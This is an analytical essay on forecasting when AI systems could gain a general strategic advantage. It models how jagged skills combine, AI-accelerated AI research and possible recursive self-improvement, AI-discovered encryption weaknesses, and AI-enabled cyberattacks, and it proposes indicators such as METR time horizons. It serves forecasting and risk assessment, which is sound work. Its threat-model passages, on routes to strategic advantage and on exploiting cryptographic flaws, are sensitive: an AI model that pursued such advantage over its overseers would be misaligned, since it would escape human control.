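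The 82% figure is even further from ordinary use. It allows up to 210 attempts at each question and assumes a judge that costs nothing and always recognises a correct answer. The attempts alone cost about 55 times as much as using the best single model. A less reliable judge would lose much of the gain. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time. With ten tries and a perfect judge, it would score 89%, its chance of being right at least once. If the judge also accepts a fifth of the wrong answers, and the owner uses the first answer it accepts, the score falls to about 55%.

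All 16 benchmarks have answers that a computer can check, so a good judge is easier to build for them than for a negotiation. Routing also can't fill a gap that every available model shares, such as weak visual judgment. Still, the study may understate the gain on long tasks, because it used one model throughout each attempt. In simulations, the advantage of ideal routing grew as the questions became more varied, and strategic work is very varied. A forecaster should therefore test the best routing system anyone has built, and treat the figure for ideal routing as an upper limit.

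### Five skills and three dates

The choice of rule can matter more than the skill forecasts themselves. Suppose five skills pass human level in 2024, 2026, 2027, 2029 and 2033, and human level is enough for the goal:

| What the goal requires | Date |
|---|---|
| All five skills | 2033 |
| All five, with people supplying the last | 2029 |
| Any two skills | 2026 |

Every row uses the same skill dates, but the answers differ by up to seven years, so two forecasters could agree about every skill and still disagree about the date of the advantage. Human level may not be enough for general strategic advantage, so the forecaster should first replace these dates with the dates when each skill reaches the level the goal requires.

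Most contests offer more than one way to win. A plan is ready when the last skill it needs arrives, and a system can compete once any one of its plans is ready. Suppose one plan needs skills that arrive in 2024 and 2033, and another needs skills that arrive in 2026 and 2027. The system can compete from 2027, when the second plan is ready, even though the first isn't ready until 2033. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, an earlier paper by Charles Jones, describes a similar pattern in whole economies. Weak links hold back production, but consumers can easily switch to the best products, so the highest levels of productivity matter more.

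How skills combine can depend on who chooses where to compete. Opponents who can choose will look for the system's worst skill, as the attackers of Go engines did, so the system will need to be good at everything they might try. One or two very strong skills may be enough if the system can choose.

This is why Jones warns that weak links could speed up AI's risks while slowing its benefits. Suppose an organisation depends on 20 systems, each with a 95% chance of surviving an attack. An attacker who tries all 20 has a 64% chance of breaking at least one. A jagged AI system could therefore do serious damage long before it could run the organisation it attacked. But damage alone isn't a general strategic advantage, because the attacker still has to reach its own goals afterwards.

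### Whether gradual skills can bring sudden change

Grace (2015) argued in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that general AI would probably take some time to cross the human range because game engines and other narrow AI usually had. She wrote that if many skills each improve gradually and pass human level at different times, combining them probably wouldn't make general performance improve much faster.

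Two of the rules support her, because under them gradual gains in each skill produce gradual gains overall. Suppose each of the five skills rises by 10 points a year, from 0 to 100, and passes human level at 50. If the overall result is the average or the weakest skill, it never rises by more than 10 points a year.

Gains are less gradual under the O-ring rule. In the twenty-step plan, raising the reliability of every step from 90% to 91% lifts the chance of success by 3 points, from 12% to 15%, while raising it from 98% to 99% lifts the chance by 15 points. Steady progress in reliability can therefore bring small gains for years and then large ones quickly.

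Amdahl's law can produce the largest change. Suppose AI does its share of a job 100 times faster than people, and people do the rest:

| Share left to people | Overall gain in speed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 times |
| 10% | 9.2 times |
| 5% | 16.8 times |
| 1% | 50 times |
| 0% | 100 times |

Removing the last 1% doubles the speed. If one breakthrough removed the last 20% within a year, output would rise about 21-fold, even though the AI would be no faster at anything it already did. Developers hope for this sudden gain when they work on a reverse salient.

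The gain in speed therefore depends heavily on how fast the human share shrinks. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, the share eventually follows a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. For example, if the share were 20% in year 5 and 10% in year 10, it might not reach 5% until year 20. The gain in speed would then rise from 4.8 times in year 5 to 9.2 in year 10 and 16.8 in year 20, which is close to what Grace expected.

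The way people organise work can also change suddenly while AI improves smoothly. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person 30 minutes, and checking the AI's work takes 20 minutes, as in the earlier example. While the AI's success rate on each step is below about 58%, doing everything by hand is fastest, so improvements in the AI don't change how the work is done. Just above that rate, it becomes faster to give the AI all ten steps in pairs. The total time doesn't jump at the switch, because both arrangements take about 300 minutes, but it then falls to about 200 minutes at a 70% success rate and 57 minutes at 90%. An observer who counted only the steps that firms had handed to AI would have seen no progress until the switch.

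Grace also gave reasons why general AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs had. Its progress might come from better algorithms or more training data, whereas progress in games may have come mostly from faster hardware. By her very rough estimate, doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 Elo points in chess, compared with 30 to 60 for doubling a chess program's hardware. General models have since gone from average to expert on some benchmarks in about three years, so even a gradual crossing may leave little time to react.

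Her argument holds best for average performance and is much weaker for a goal that requires every skill, because the strong skills keep improving while the last one catches up. In the example with five skills, the first will have had nine years of further progress by 2033. A system that becomes able to pursue the whole goal could then be far above human level at most of the skills required. But a forecaster who had been tracking the fifth skill would have anticipated the change.

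### Whether a higher floor makes peaks matter more

Morris and colleagues propose that a rising floor is an early sign of danger, for two reasons. They expect new peaks to appear more easily in a system that is already competent at most things. They also argue that complex harmful plans need several skills at once, so a higher floor lets a system make better use of its peaks. They present both as hypotheses for others to test.

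CES gives a simple check on the second reason. Suppose a system's best skill doubles from 100 to 200, and its other skill is either 1 or 50:

| Elasticity σ | Gain when the other skill is 1 | Gain when the other skill is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 29.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 13.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hypothesis holds in the two middle rows, where the same improvement is worth far more to the system with the higher floor. It fails at both extremes. If skills can fully replace each other, a peak is worth the same whatever the floor. If only the weakest skill counts, raising the peak never helps.

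The relevant floor is the system's lowest level among the skills a plan still needs after any workarounds. A system that can't judge everyday images has a low floor on most lists of skills, but this won't hold it back in a contest fought entirely through contracts and email. Morris and colleagues similarly say that jagged systems could transform society long before their floor is high across all skills, though they think some minimum of memory or planning is probably necessary before any peak has much effect.

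The idea that a higher floor produces more peaks has less support. The general factor in test scores is consistent with this idea, but companies that work on everything at once would produce the same pattern.

A forecaster can find out which row of the table best fits a real contest by improving one skill at a time. Suppose a system wins 40 of 100 simulated negotiations on its own, 60 when a human expert handles its weakest skill, and only 41 when a better model handles its strongest. This would suggest that the skills can't easily replace each other in these negotiations, and that progress on the weakest skill should change the forecast much more than further progress on the strongest.

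## Check the model against AI research, mathematics and cybersecurity

Nobody has run that experiment in a real strategic contest. But AI improved quickly at AI research, mathematics and cybersecurity in 2026, and each field gives some evidence about how a very strong skill combines with weaker ones and who benefits.

### What research agents can do alone

AI research matters most of the three because better research could improve every other skill. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, covers the coding agents that the company's researchers use, which are AI systems that write and run code over many steps. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often the agents finished a task without human help:

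| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | – | 25% |

Serving code may be harder than monitoring for people too, so the gap between the last two rows isn't a direct measure of jaggedness. But an average can obscure the fact that engineers still have to step in on three-quarters of the serving code they delegate.

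The rates also depend on what researchers choose to delegate. They may hand over tasks they expect to go well, which raises the success rate, or try harder tasks as the agents improve, which lowers it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) explains that, for similar figures in September, an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded and the company left out uncertain cases.

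If a project consists of five independent tasks of two to four hours each, all of which must succeed, agents with a 46% success rate on such tasks would complete it unaided only 2% of the time. But a researcher who takes over whenever an agent fails would have to do only 2.7 of the five tasks on average, compared with 3.9 in March. The agents are therefore poor researchers on their own but already useful assistants. This is consistent with OpenAI's September data, in which over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

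Naam emphasises that the agents are still unreliable. Benchmark trends suggested that by 1 September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. His comparison implies that the equivalent figure for real work inside OpenAI was about 12 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure, so any single figure deserves some suspicion.

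### From more code to faster progress

Three measures of speedup at Anthropic get smaller as they get closer to actual progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much output as they would have without AI, and the company thought this estimate was somewhat too high. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

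METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic's progress, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

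Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the tasks also had clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check much of the reasoning.

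The drop from eight to four to two is roughly what a forecaster would expect if coding is only part of research. If coding was half of the work and became eight times faster while the rest stayed the same, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.8. The match may be a coincidence, since the three figures cover different periods and lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. Even so, the figures are evidence against any rule that a large gain in one skill brings an equal gain in the overall result.

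Early results from a test called InnovationEval suggest that AI cannot yet automate AI research and development (Owen, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). This is compatible with METR's finding, because a lab can double its pace long before it can do without its staff.

### Why research could lift other skills

An AI system that is good at AI research can help build its successor, unlike a superhuman chess engine. The work includes designing improvements, writing tests, running experiments and catching bugs. If agents do these jobs better, the next model arrives sooner or is more capable, and it can do the same jobs even better. Some of what they discover, such as a more efficient way to train, would improve a model's negotiation as much as its coding.

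Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Suppose each improvement makes research 30% faster, and the first takes 12 months. If later improvements are equally hard to find, the second takes about nine months and the third about seven. But if each improvement takes 30% more work than the last, every one takes 12 months, and AI's help only keeps progress from slowing down.

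In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He adds that METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial speed-up, which makes wishful interpretation less likely. But he notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders are least able to judge that part of the finding.

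Faster research may also improve some skills much later than others. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, Cotra describes Narayanan's view that the outside world limits the pace of AI progress. A self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to learn from its failures in real conditions. Collecting that data takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Likewise, a thousand automated researchers couldn't find out in a week whether a five-year alliance will hold. Faster research is therefore likely to improve skills with quick feedback first, and these are already AI's strongest.

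### Compute, experiments and judgement

The most concrete obstacle is computing power, which OpenAI expects to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. Suppose progress depends equally on research labour and computing, and AI quadruples the labour while computing stays the same. Progress doubles if the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, progress rises only 1.6-fold, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

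One reply is that AI can get more out of the same chips. Anthropic asks each new model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. But the code is small, the goal is fixed, and engineers have already spent years improving the code for full-sized models, so a 52-fold cut in the cost of training one is unlikely.

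An episode at OpenAI suggests that computing is scarce. In August the company required its Astra model to run in more secure research environments, and the computing that researchers used for experiments on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing went to work on other models, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting.

Experiments are another limit, because a result from a small, cheap one may not hold at full size. Anthropic had Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. Yet their solution didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. If discoveries have to be retested at full size,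 agents can produce many more candidates without increasing the number of expensive tests that can be run.

People also have to check what agents produce. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it, so it also has Claude review code. In a retrospective test, an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website, but missed the rest.

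Judgement, the ability to choose which problems matter and which results to trust, is the hardest of these obstacles to measure. At OpenAI, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents wrote in August. To look for signs of improvement, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A second Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025. For the best model of April 2026, the figure was 64%. Because the researcher had chosen badly in every case, the result shows that models are improving but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

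Anthropic argues that judgement may not hold progress back much, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and few come from a brilliant new idea. Amdahl's law lends this some support. If choosing a direction takes 5% of the work and AI made the rest instantaneous, research would still go 20 times faster, though computing power would probably become the limit long before research reached that speed.

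So a lack of judgement is a serious obstacle to an AI system that does research alone, but much less of one to a company with a few hundred good researchers. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's view that people are still central to AI development. For now, the advantage from automated research belongs to the company, and outsiders may learn of it late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

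### What followed from the mathematics results

AI's strongest results of 2026 were in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. On 4 December more OpenAI papers disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar reported that the main result has a computer-checked proof in Lean.

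The success rate in October is as informative as the results. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made progress on about 9% of them. That is an excellent result in mathematics, because a failed attempt matters little and experts or software can pick out the successes. Mathematics is therefore close to the "foolproof" work that Garett Jones described, unlike most strategic action.

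The results brought OpenAI prestige, but little that would help it win a contest against a government or a rival company. Constructing an unusual sphere doesn't bring in customers or allies. OpenAI also published its proofs, so competitors could use them the same day.

One result has a more obvious practical use. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and engineers use it in many products, including medical scanners and mobile phones. The standard method needs about n log n steps for n measurements. On 24 November OpenAI proved that, in a standard mathematical model of such calculations, about n√(log n) steps are enough and no method can do better. For a million measurements, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new method would be at most about 4.5 times faster if the constant factors omitted from these formulas were equal. They may well differ, and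 the old method could still be faster in practice. Even the full gain would be a useful improvement to only one component of these products, and it would be available to everyone.

There is also little sign that strength in mathematics brought the other strategic skills with it. GPT-6 Astra excelled at mathematics but failed most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The October model may be better at such work, but OpenAI hasn't released it, so few outsiders can test it. Two months is also a short time for people to find a use for a new mathematical method.

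### When mathematics breaks a lock

Cryptography is the main exception, because a purely mathematical discovery there can matter to a government immediately. Encryption keeps messages secret, and digital signatures prove who sent them. Both rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. An AI system that found a quicker way to solve them would have something valuable even if it couldn't negotiate, plan or see.

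An early warning came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new weaknesses in a proposed signature scheme and in a simplified version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered that some cryptographic methods used to secure the internet are weaker than experts had believed. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before any AI found them. The companies named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They wrote that the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and are unaffected.

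Officials had already described the discoveries in two different ways. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on 2 December three US agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." Both statements can be true if the flaws are serious but take time or unusual resources to exploit. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. It also saw no immediate threat.

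This is the clearest case so far of a single peak with strategic importance, which comes from what other people have built on the mathematics. The same ability applied to the shape of four-dimensional spheres produced a beautiful result but gave no leverage over anyone. A forecaster judging which peaks are dangerous therefore needs to consider what depends on them as well as how high they are.

### Who could use the advantage

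To exploit a weakness in encryption, a government would have to obtain the protected messages, work out which of them matter, and act on them without revealing how it knew. If it managed each of these three steps 70% of the time, it would benefit about a third of the time. A state with a large intelligence service already has people for every step, while a small company or an AI system running on its own has almost none and would gain far less from the same discovery.

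The combination rule here therefore requires every step, but the owner doesn't need AI to supply the missing ones. That is why one AI skill can matter strategically without a broad range of others, if its owner is already a capable organisation. It also means the discovery strengthens already powerful actors the most.

The two companies and the governments they have worked with now hold most of the knowledge about the weaknesses. The Rupture Brief describes this knowledge as becoming their private holding. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that officials and the companies coordinated their messages after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. The people who knew most also controlled what everyone else learned, although giving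 details would have helped attackers as well.

Such a secret may not last. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, and they point out in their statement that other countries have laboratories too. Suppose five other groups each had an independent 20% chance of finding the same weaknesses within a year. The chance that at least one would succeed is 67%. If a government kept the discovery to itself, its own security would depend on all five failing, because its banks and agencies use the same algorithms as everyone else.

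### Cheaper attacks and slower repairs

In ordinary hacking, by contrast, the advantage went to many people with fairly ordinary AI rather than to whoever had the best model. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop, these attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were of familiar kinds, but faster, cheaper and more persistent.

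Making attacks cheaper can matter as much as making them more skilled. Suppose one attempted break-in in 1,000 succeeds and each attempt costs $50 in labor, so each success costs $50,000. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $1, a success costs $1,000, and many more targets become worth attacking. But if better security stops 95% of the attempts that would have worked, the cost of a success rises to $20,000. The British agency judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The gain from AI therefore depends heavily on whether defenders follow the security practices they already know.

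Many don't have the staff. In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets. Some signatories sell both the AI and the protection against it, but the rise in attacks that autumn suggests they were right that the threat was growing.

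Companies can also limit who gets the strongest tools. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity skill and planned to limit its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. This gives defenders a head start, but it doesn't restrict open models, which attackers were already using, and it lets a private company decide whom to trust.

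Defenders can use AI to find flaws too, but they still have to fix them. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to patching them fast enough. Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws a month and programmers can fix 300. After a year, 8,400 remain. If a better model finds 2,000 a month, 20,400 remain, and the software is no safer unless the programmers fix the worst ones first. It may be less safe if attackers find the same flaws. Doubling repairs would help more than doubling discoveries.

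Replacing cryptography is slower still, because organisations have to find every place they use the old algorithms and often have to change both ends of a connection. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to the new standards to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, but they have more money, more engineers and better AI than almost anyone else. A hospital may have to wait for each device maker to issue an update, and a bank that has switched may still exchange data with a supplier that hasn't.

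Each system that switches to new encryption reduces what a holder of the secret can do, so the advantage shrinks over time even if nobody else discovers the secret. Some advantage may remain, because new encryption can't protect messages that someone copied years ago and kept. If the weaknesses make those messages readable, an intelligence service with a large archive would benefit even after every system had switched. But that is far less valuable than reading rivals' current plans, which the rivals can start protecting now because mathematicians had a replacement ready before AI found the flaw.

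## Choose indicators and set thresholds

The companies that found the cryptographic weaknesses told the US government before they told the public. Outside forecasters can't count on hearing about a decisive result early, so they have to base most of their forecast on indicators, which are quantities that somebody measures and publishes repeatedly.

### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator should correspond to a step in the forecaster's model of how skills combine. If an AI system keeps losing negotiations because it can't tell when the other side is bluffing, a higher mathematics score is no reason to expect it to gain an advantage sooner. Forecasters can check an indicator by trying to complete the sentence "if this number doubled, the system could now…" with something the goal requires.

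An indicator should also be hard to train for directly. Developers can generate millions of practice puzzles for a test with exact answers, but they can't generate millions of year-long businesses for a model to practise running. This conflicts with the need to repeat the measurement on each new model, because tests that are easy to repeat are usually easy to practise on. Using new questions each time helps, but they may be harder or easier than the old ones.

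Finally, indicators must be reported early enough for someone to act on them. If testers publish every three months and each report takes two months to prepare, the latest figure can be five months old. A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months will have grown 2.6-fold by then, so the threshold for action should be well below the level that would cause alarm. The business contests are a good way to settle the question, but they take a year, which is too slow to give much warning.

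### METR's task-length measure

The best-known indicator is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that an AI agent is predicted to complete with a stated reliability. To estimate task lengths, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates.

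A 40-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human professionals about 40 hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The professionals knew little about each task beforehand, so 40 hours is closer to a new employee's week than to an experienced one's.

METR updated the measure in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The pace has surprised even specialists. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that by March she thought this much too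 conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

Strategic work usually requires more than 50% reliability. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. A 40-hour horizon at 50% would shrink to 13 hours at 80% and 35 minutes at 99%. The measured gap can be much wider. The first published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%, a 14-fold difference. A gap that wide suggests that many results depend on something other than task length, such as a missing skill that even some short tasks require.

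The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the measured horizon were 40 hours, the true one could be as low as 17 hours or as high as 92. At the current pace, an error of that size in either direction equals only about four months of progress.

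However, equal multiples may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* goes further, arguing that the shape of the fitted curve and developers' training on similar tasks together make steady doubling almost automatic. If so, the newly solved tasks are still real achievements, but the regular trend is weaker evidence about future progress.

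The largest uncertainty is whether the measure describes real work. A person works about 2,000 hours in a year, so that is a reasonable target for a system that has to run a company for a year. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon of 26.7 hours that Naam took from benchmark trends would reach 2,000 hours in about 22 months. At the same rate, his 12-minute figure for OpenAI's own research tasks would take about four years to get there. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends imply, so four years may be too short.

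One model above the trend should therefore change a forecast very little. A narrowing gap between benchmark tasks and real work would matter much more. If the gap fell from 133-fold to less than 10-fold, the case for the longer estimate would be much weaker.

### The weakest strategic skill

When a plan needs every skill on a list, progress on the AI's weakest skill should change the forecast most. The forecaster has to decide on the list in advance and account for workarounds, so that weakness in a skill people or other software can supply doesn't lower the forecast.

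Nobody publishes such a reading for strategy. The nearest substitute is the set of judgement tasks on AI research in METR's November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet the same models could finish a week of well-specified technical work, so there is a large gap between their technical skill and their judgement even within a single field.

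Progress is hard to track when every result is zero, because a model that almost succeeded gets the same score as one that was nowhere near. METR could instead ask how many hours of editing each design would need before its staff would use it. That number would start to fall before the first success.

The lowest score in a profile also tends to be too low. If five skills are equal and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the lowest score will average about 6 points below the true level. Testers should repeat the test with the lowest score, using new questions, before anyone relies on the result. If the repeat confirms a rise in the weakest skill, such as from no useful designs to one in ten, that rise should change the forecast more than another doubling of the time horizon.

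### Tasks that need many skills at once

An integration task is a long test that a system can pass only by combining many skills. The forecaster does not have to guess how easily one skill can replace another, because the result already reflects this.

AI has so far scored much lower on these tests than on its best exams. In June 2026, a program following fixed rules still beat every model at running the simulated software company, and GPT-6 Astra completed only about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. In multi-party negotiation, Cicero's 2022 results are still the clearest comparison with people, so a new series of games between current general models and experienced Diplomacy players would be very informative.

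Averages can hide the failures that matter most in these tests. Margondai and colleagues describe an older simulation of a vending business in which every model had some runs that fell into a loop of errors and never recovered. If a system has a 90% chance each year of doubling its money and a 10% chance of losing everything, its average result for one year looks excellent, but it has only a 35% chance of surviving ten years. Testers should report the share of runs that collapse alongside the average.

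The length of a test can reverse its result. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are long obsolete, but the reversal shows why a short business simulation is weak evidence of how agents would perform in a long one.

A forecast should rise only modestly if an AI beats the fixed-rule program, but a lot if it beats a team of experienced managers in live competition after equal practice.

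### Forecasting against the best forecasters

Prediction is the strategic skill in which AI has the strongest results. Researchers usually measure it with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference, over many questions, between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, while someone who answers 80% for events that happen 80% of the time scores 0.16.

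AI did better in both the Kickstarter and the Wall Street comparisons, but neither included winners of forecasting tournaments. Showing that AI is superhuman at prediction would require comparing it with them. An organised group could also pool forecasts from several of these winners.

Differences among very good forecasters are small, so the comparison needs a lot of questions. If the AI's true Brier score is 0.01 lower, and the score difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, testers would need about 1,800 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The questions should concern future events, because a model may have read about past ones in training. Both sides also need the same access to prediction markets, or a system could do well by copying the market price.

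Forecasting tests miss much of a strategist's work because the testers choose the questions. A chief executive has to notice that a supplier might fail before anyone can ask how likely that is. Even a clear win over the best forecasters should therefore raise the estimate only slightly. Existing results already make a win fairly likely, so a clear loss would be more surprising and should lower the estimate by more.

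### How much people still decide

Spending is useful evidence, because an organisation spending its own money has a reason to find out whether people still help. In the budget test, AI has taken over a field when the best plan spends nothing on human help.

Actual spending can be misleading when prices change. Suppose a project spends $600 on people and $400 on AI. If the price of AI falls by 90% and the project uses five times as much, its spending on AI falls to $200. The human share of the budget then rises from 60% to 75%, even though AI is doing far more of the work. Laws and customers may also require a person whose contribution is purely formal.

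Counting decisions avoids the price problem. A company could record how often a manager changes a major decision that its AI system proposes, and whether the change helps. A manager who approves 100 proposals without changes may still be needed, because the true rate of useful changes could be as high as 3%, and one of those changes might prevent a disaster.

Experiments can measure how much time a better model saves people. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study was small and covered a single technical task with an exact score. It would make a good indicator if it were repeated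 with each new model and on tasks such as preparing for a negotiation.

People at OpenAI still set the direction of research and take over when agents fail. The forecast should rise when an organisation removes people from important decisions and its results remain competitive. Removing people only to save money is much weaker evidence.

### Cost per completed task

A system that can do a task only at great expense gives its owner little advantage. The relevant cost includes failed attempts and the work of checking them:

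> cost per completed task = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

If an attempt costs $20, checking it costs $60 and the system succeeds a quarter of the time, each completed task costs $320. An expert who charges $200 is cheaper. Cutting the cost of an attempt to $2 lowers the total only to $248, while doubling the success rate lowers it to $160. A fall in AI prices can therefore matter less than a gain in reliability.

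Published comparisons often leave out most of this. Margondai and colleagues point out that a widely repeated comparison, in which models do professional tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than people, counts only the time and money spent running the model. It excludes explaining the task, checking the result and fitting it into other work.

The formula also assumes that another attempt might succeed. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its 50% horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks have a 50% success rate, ten tries at each task would complete about 67% of them all, compared with 99.9% if every task had a 50% chance on each try. Testers should report the share of tasks that a system never completes, because paying for more attempts won't complete them.

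If an AI system matches the quality of an expert team's work at a lower total cost, the forecast should rise for any goal that its owner can pursue by running many copies. The forecast for a treaty negotiation should change little, because the negotiation happens only once.

### Why a forecast needs several measures

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) tested whether the public record lets forecasters choose the best indicator and extend its trend. Costa assembled data on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, intending to predict capability from the computing power used in training. Only seven systems had both an estimate of that computing power and a METR 50% horizon. Companies had kept training computing power secret for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system from 2026 in the sample. None of the 35 openly available systems had a METR measurement.

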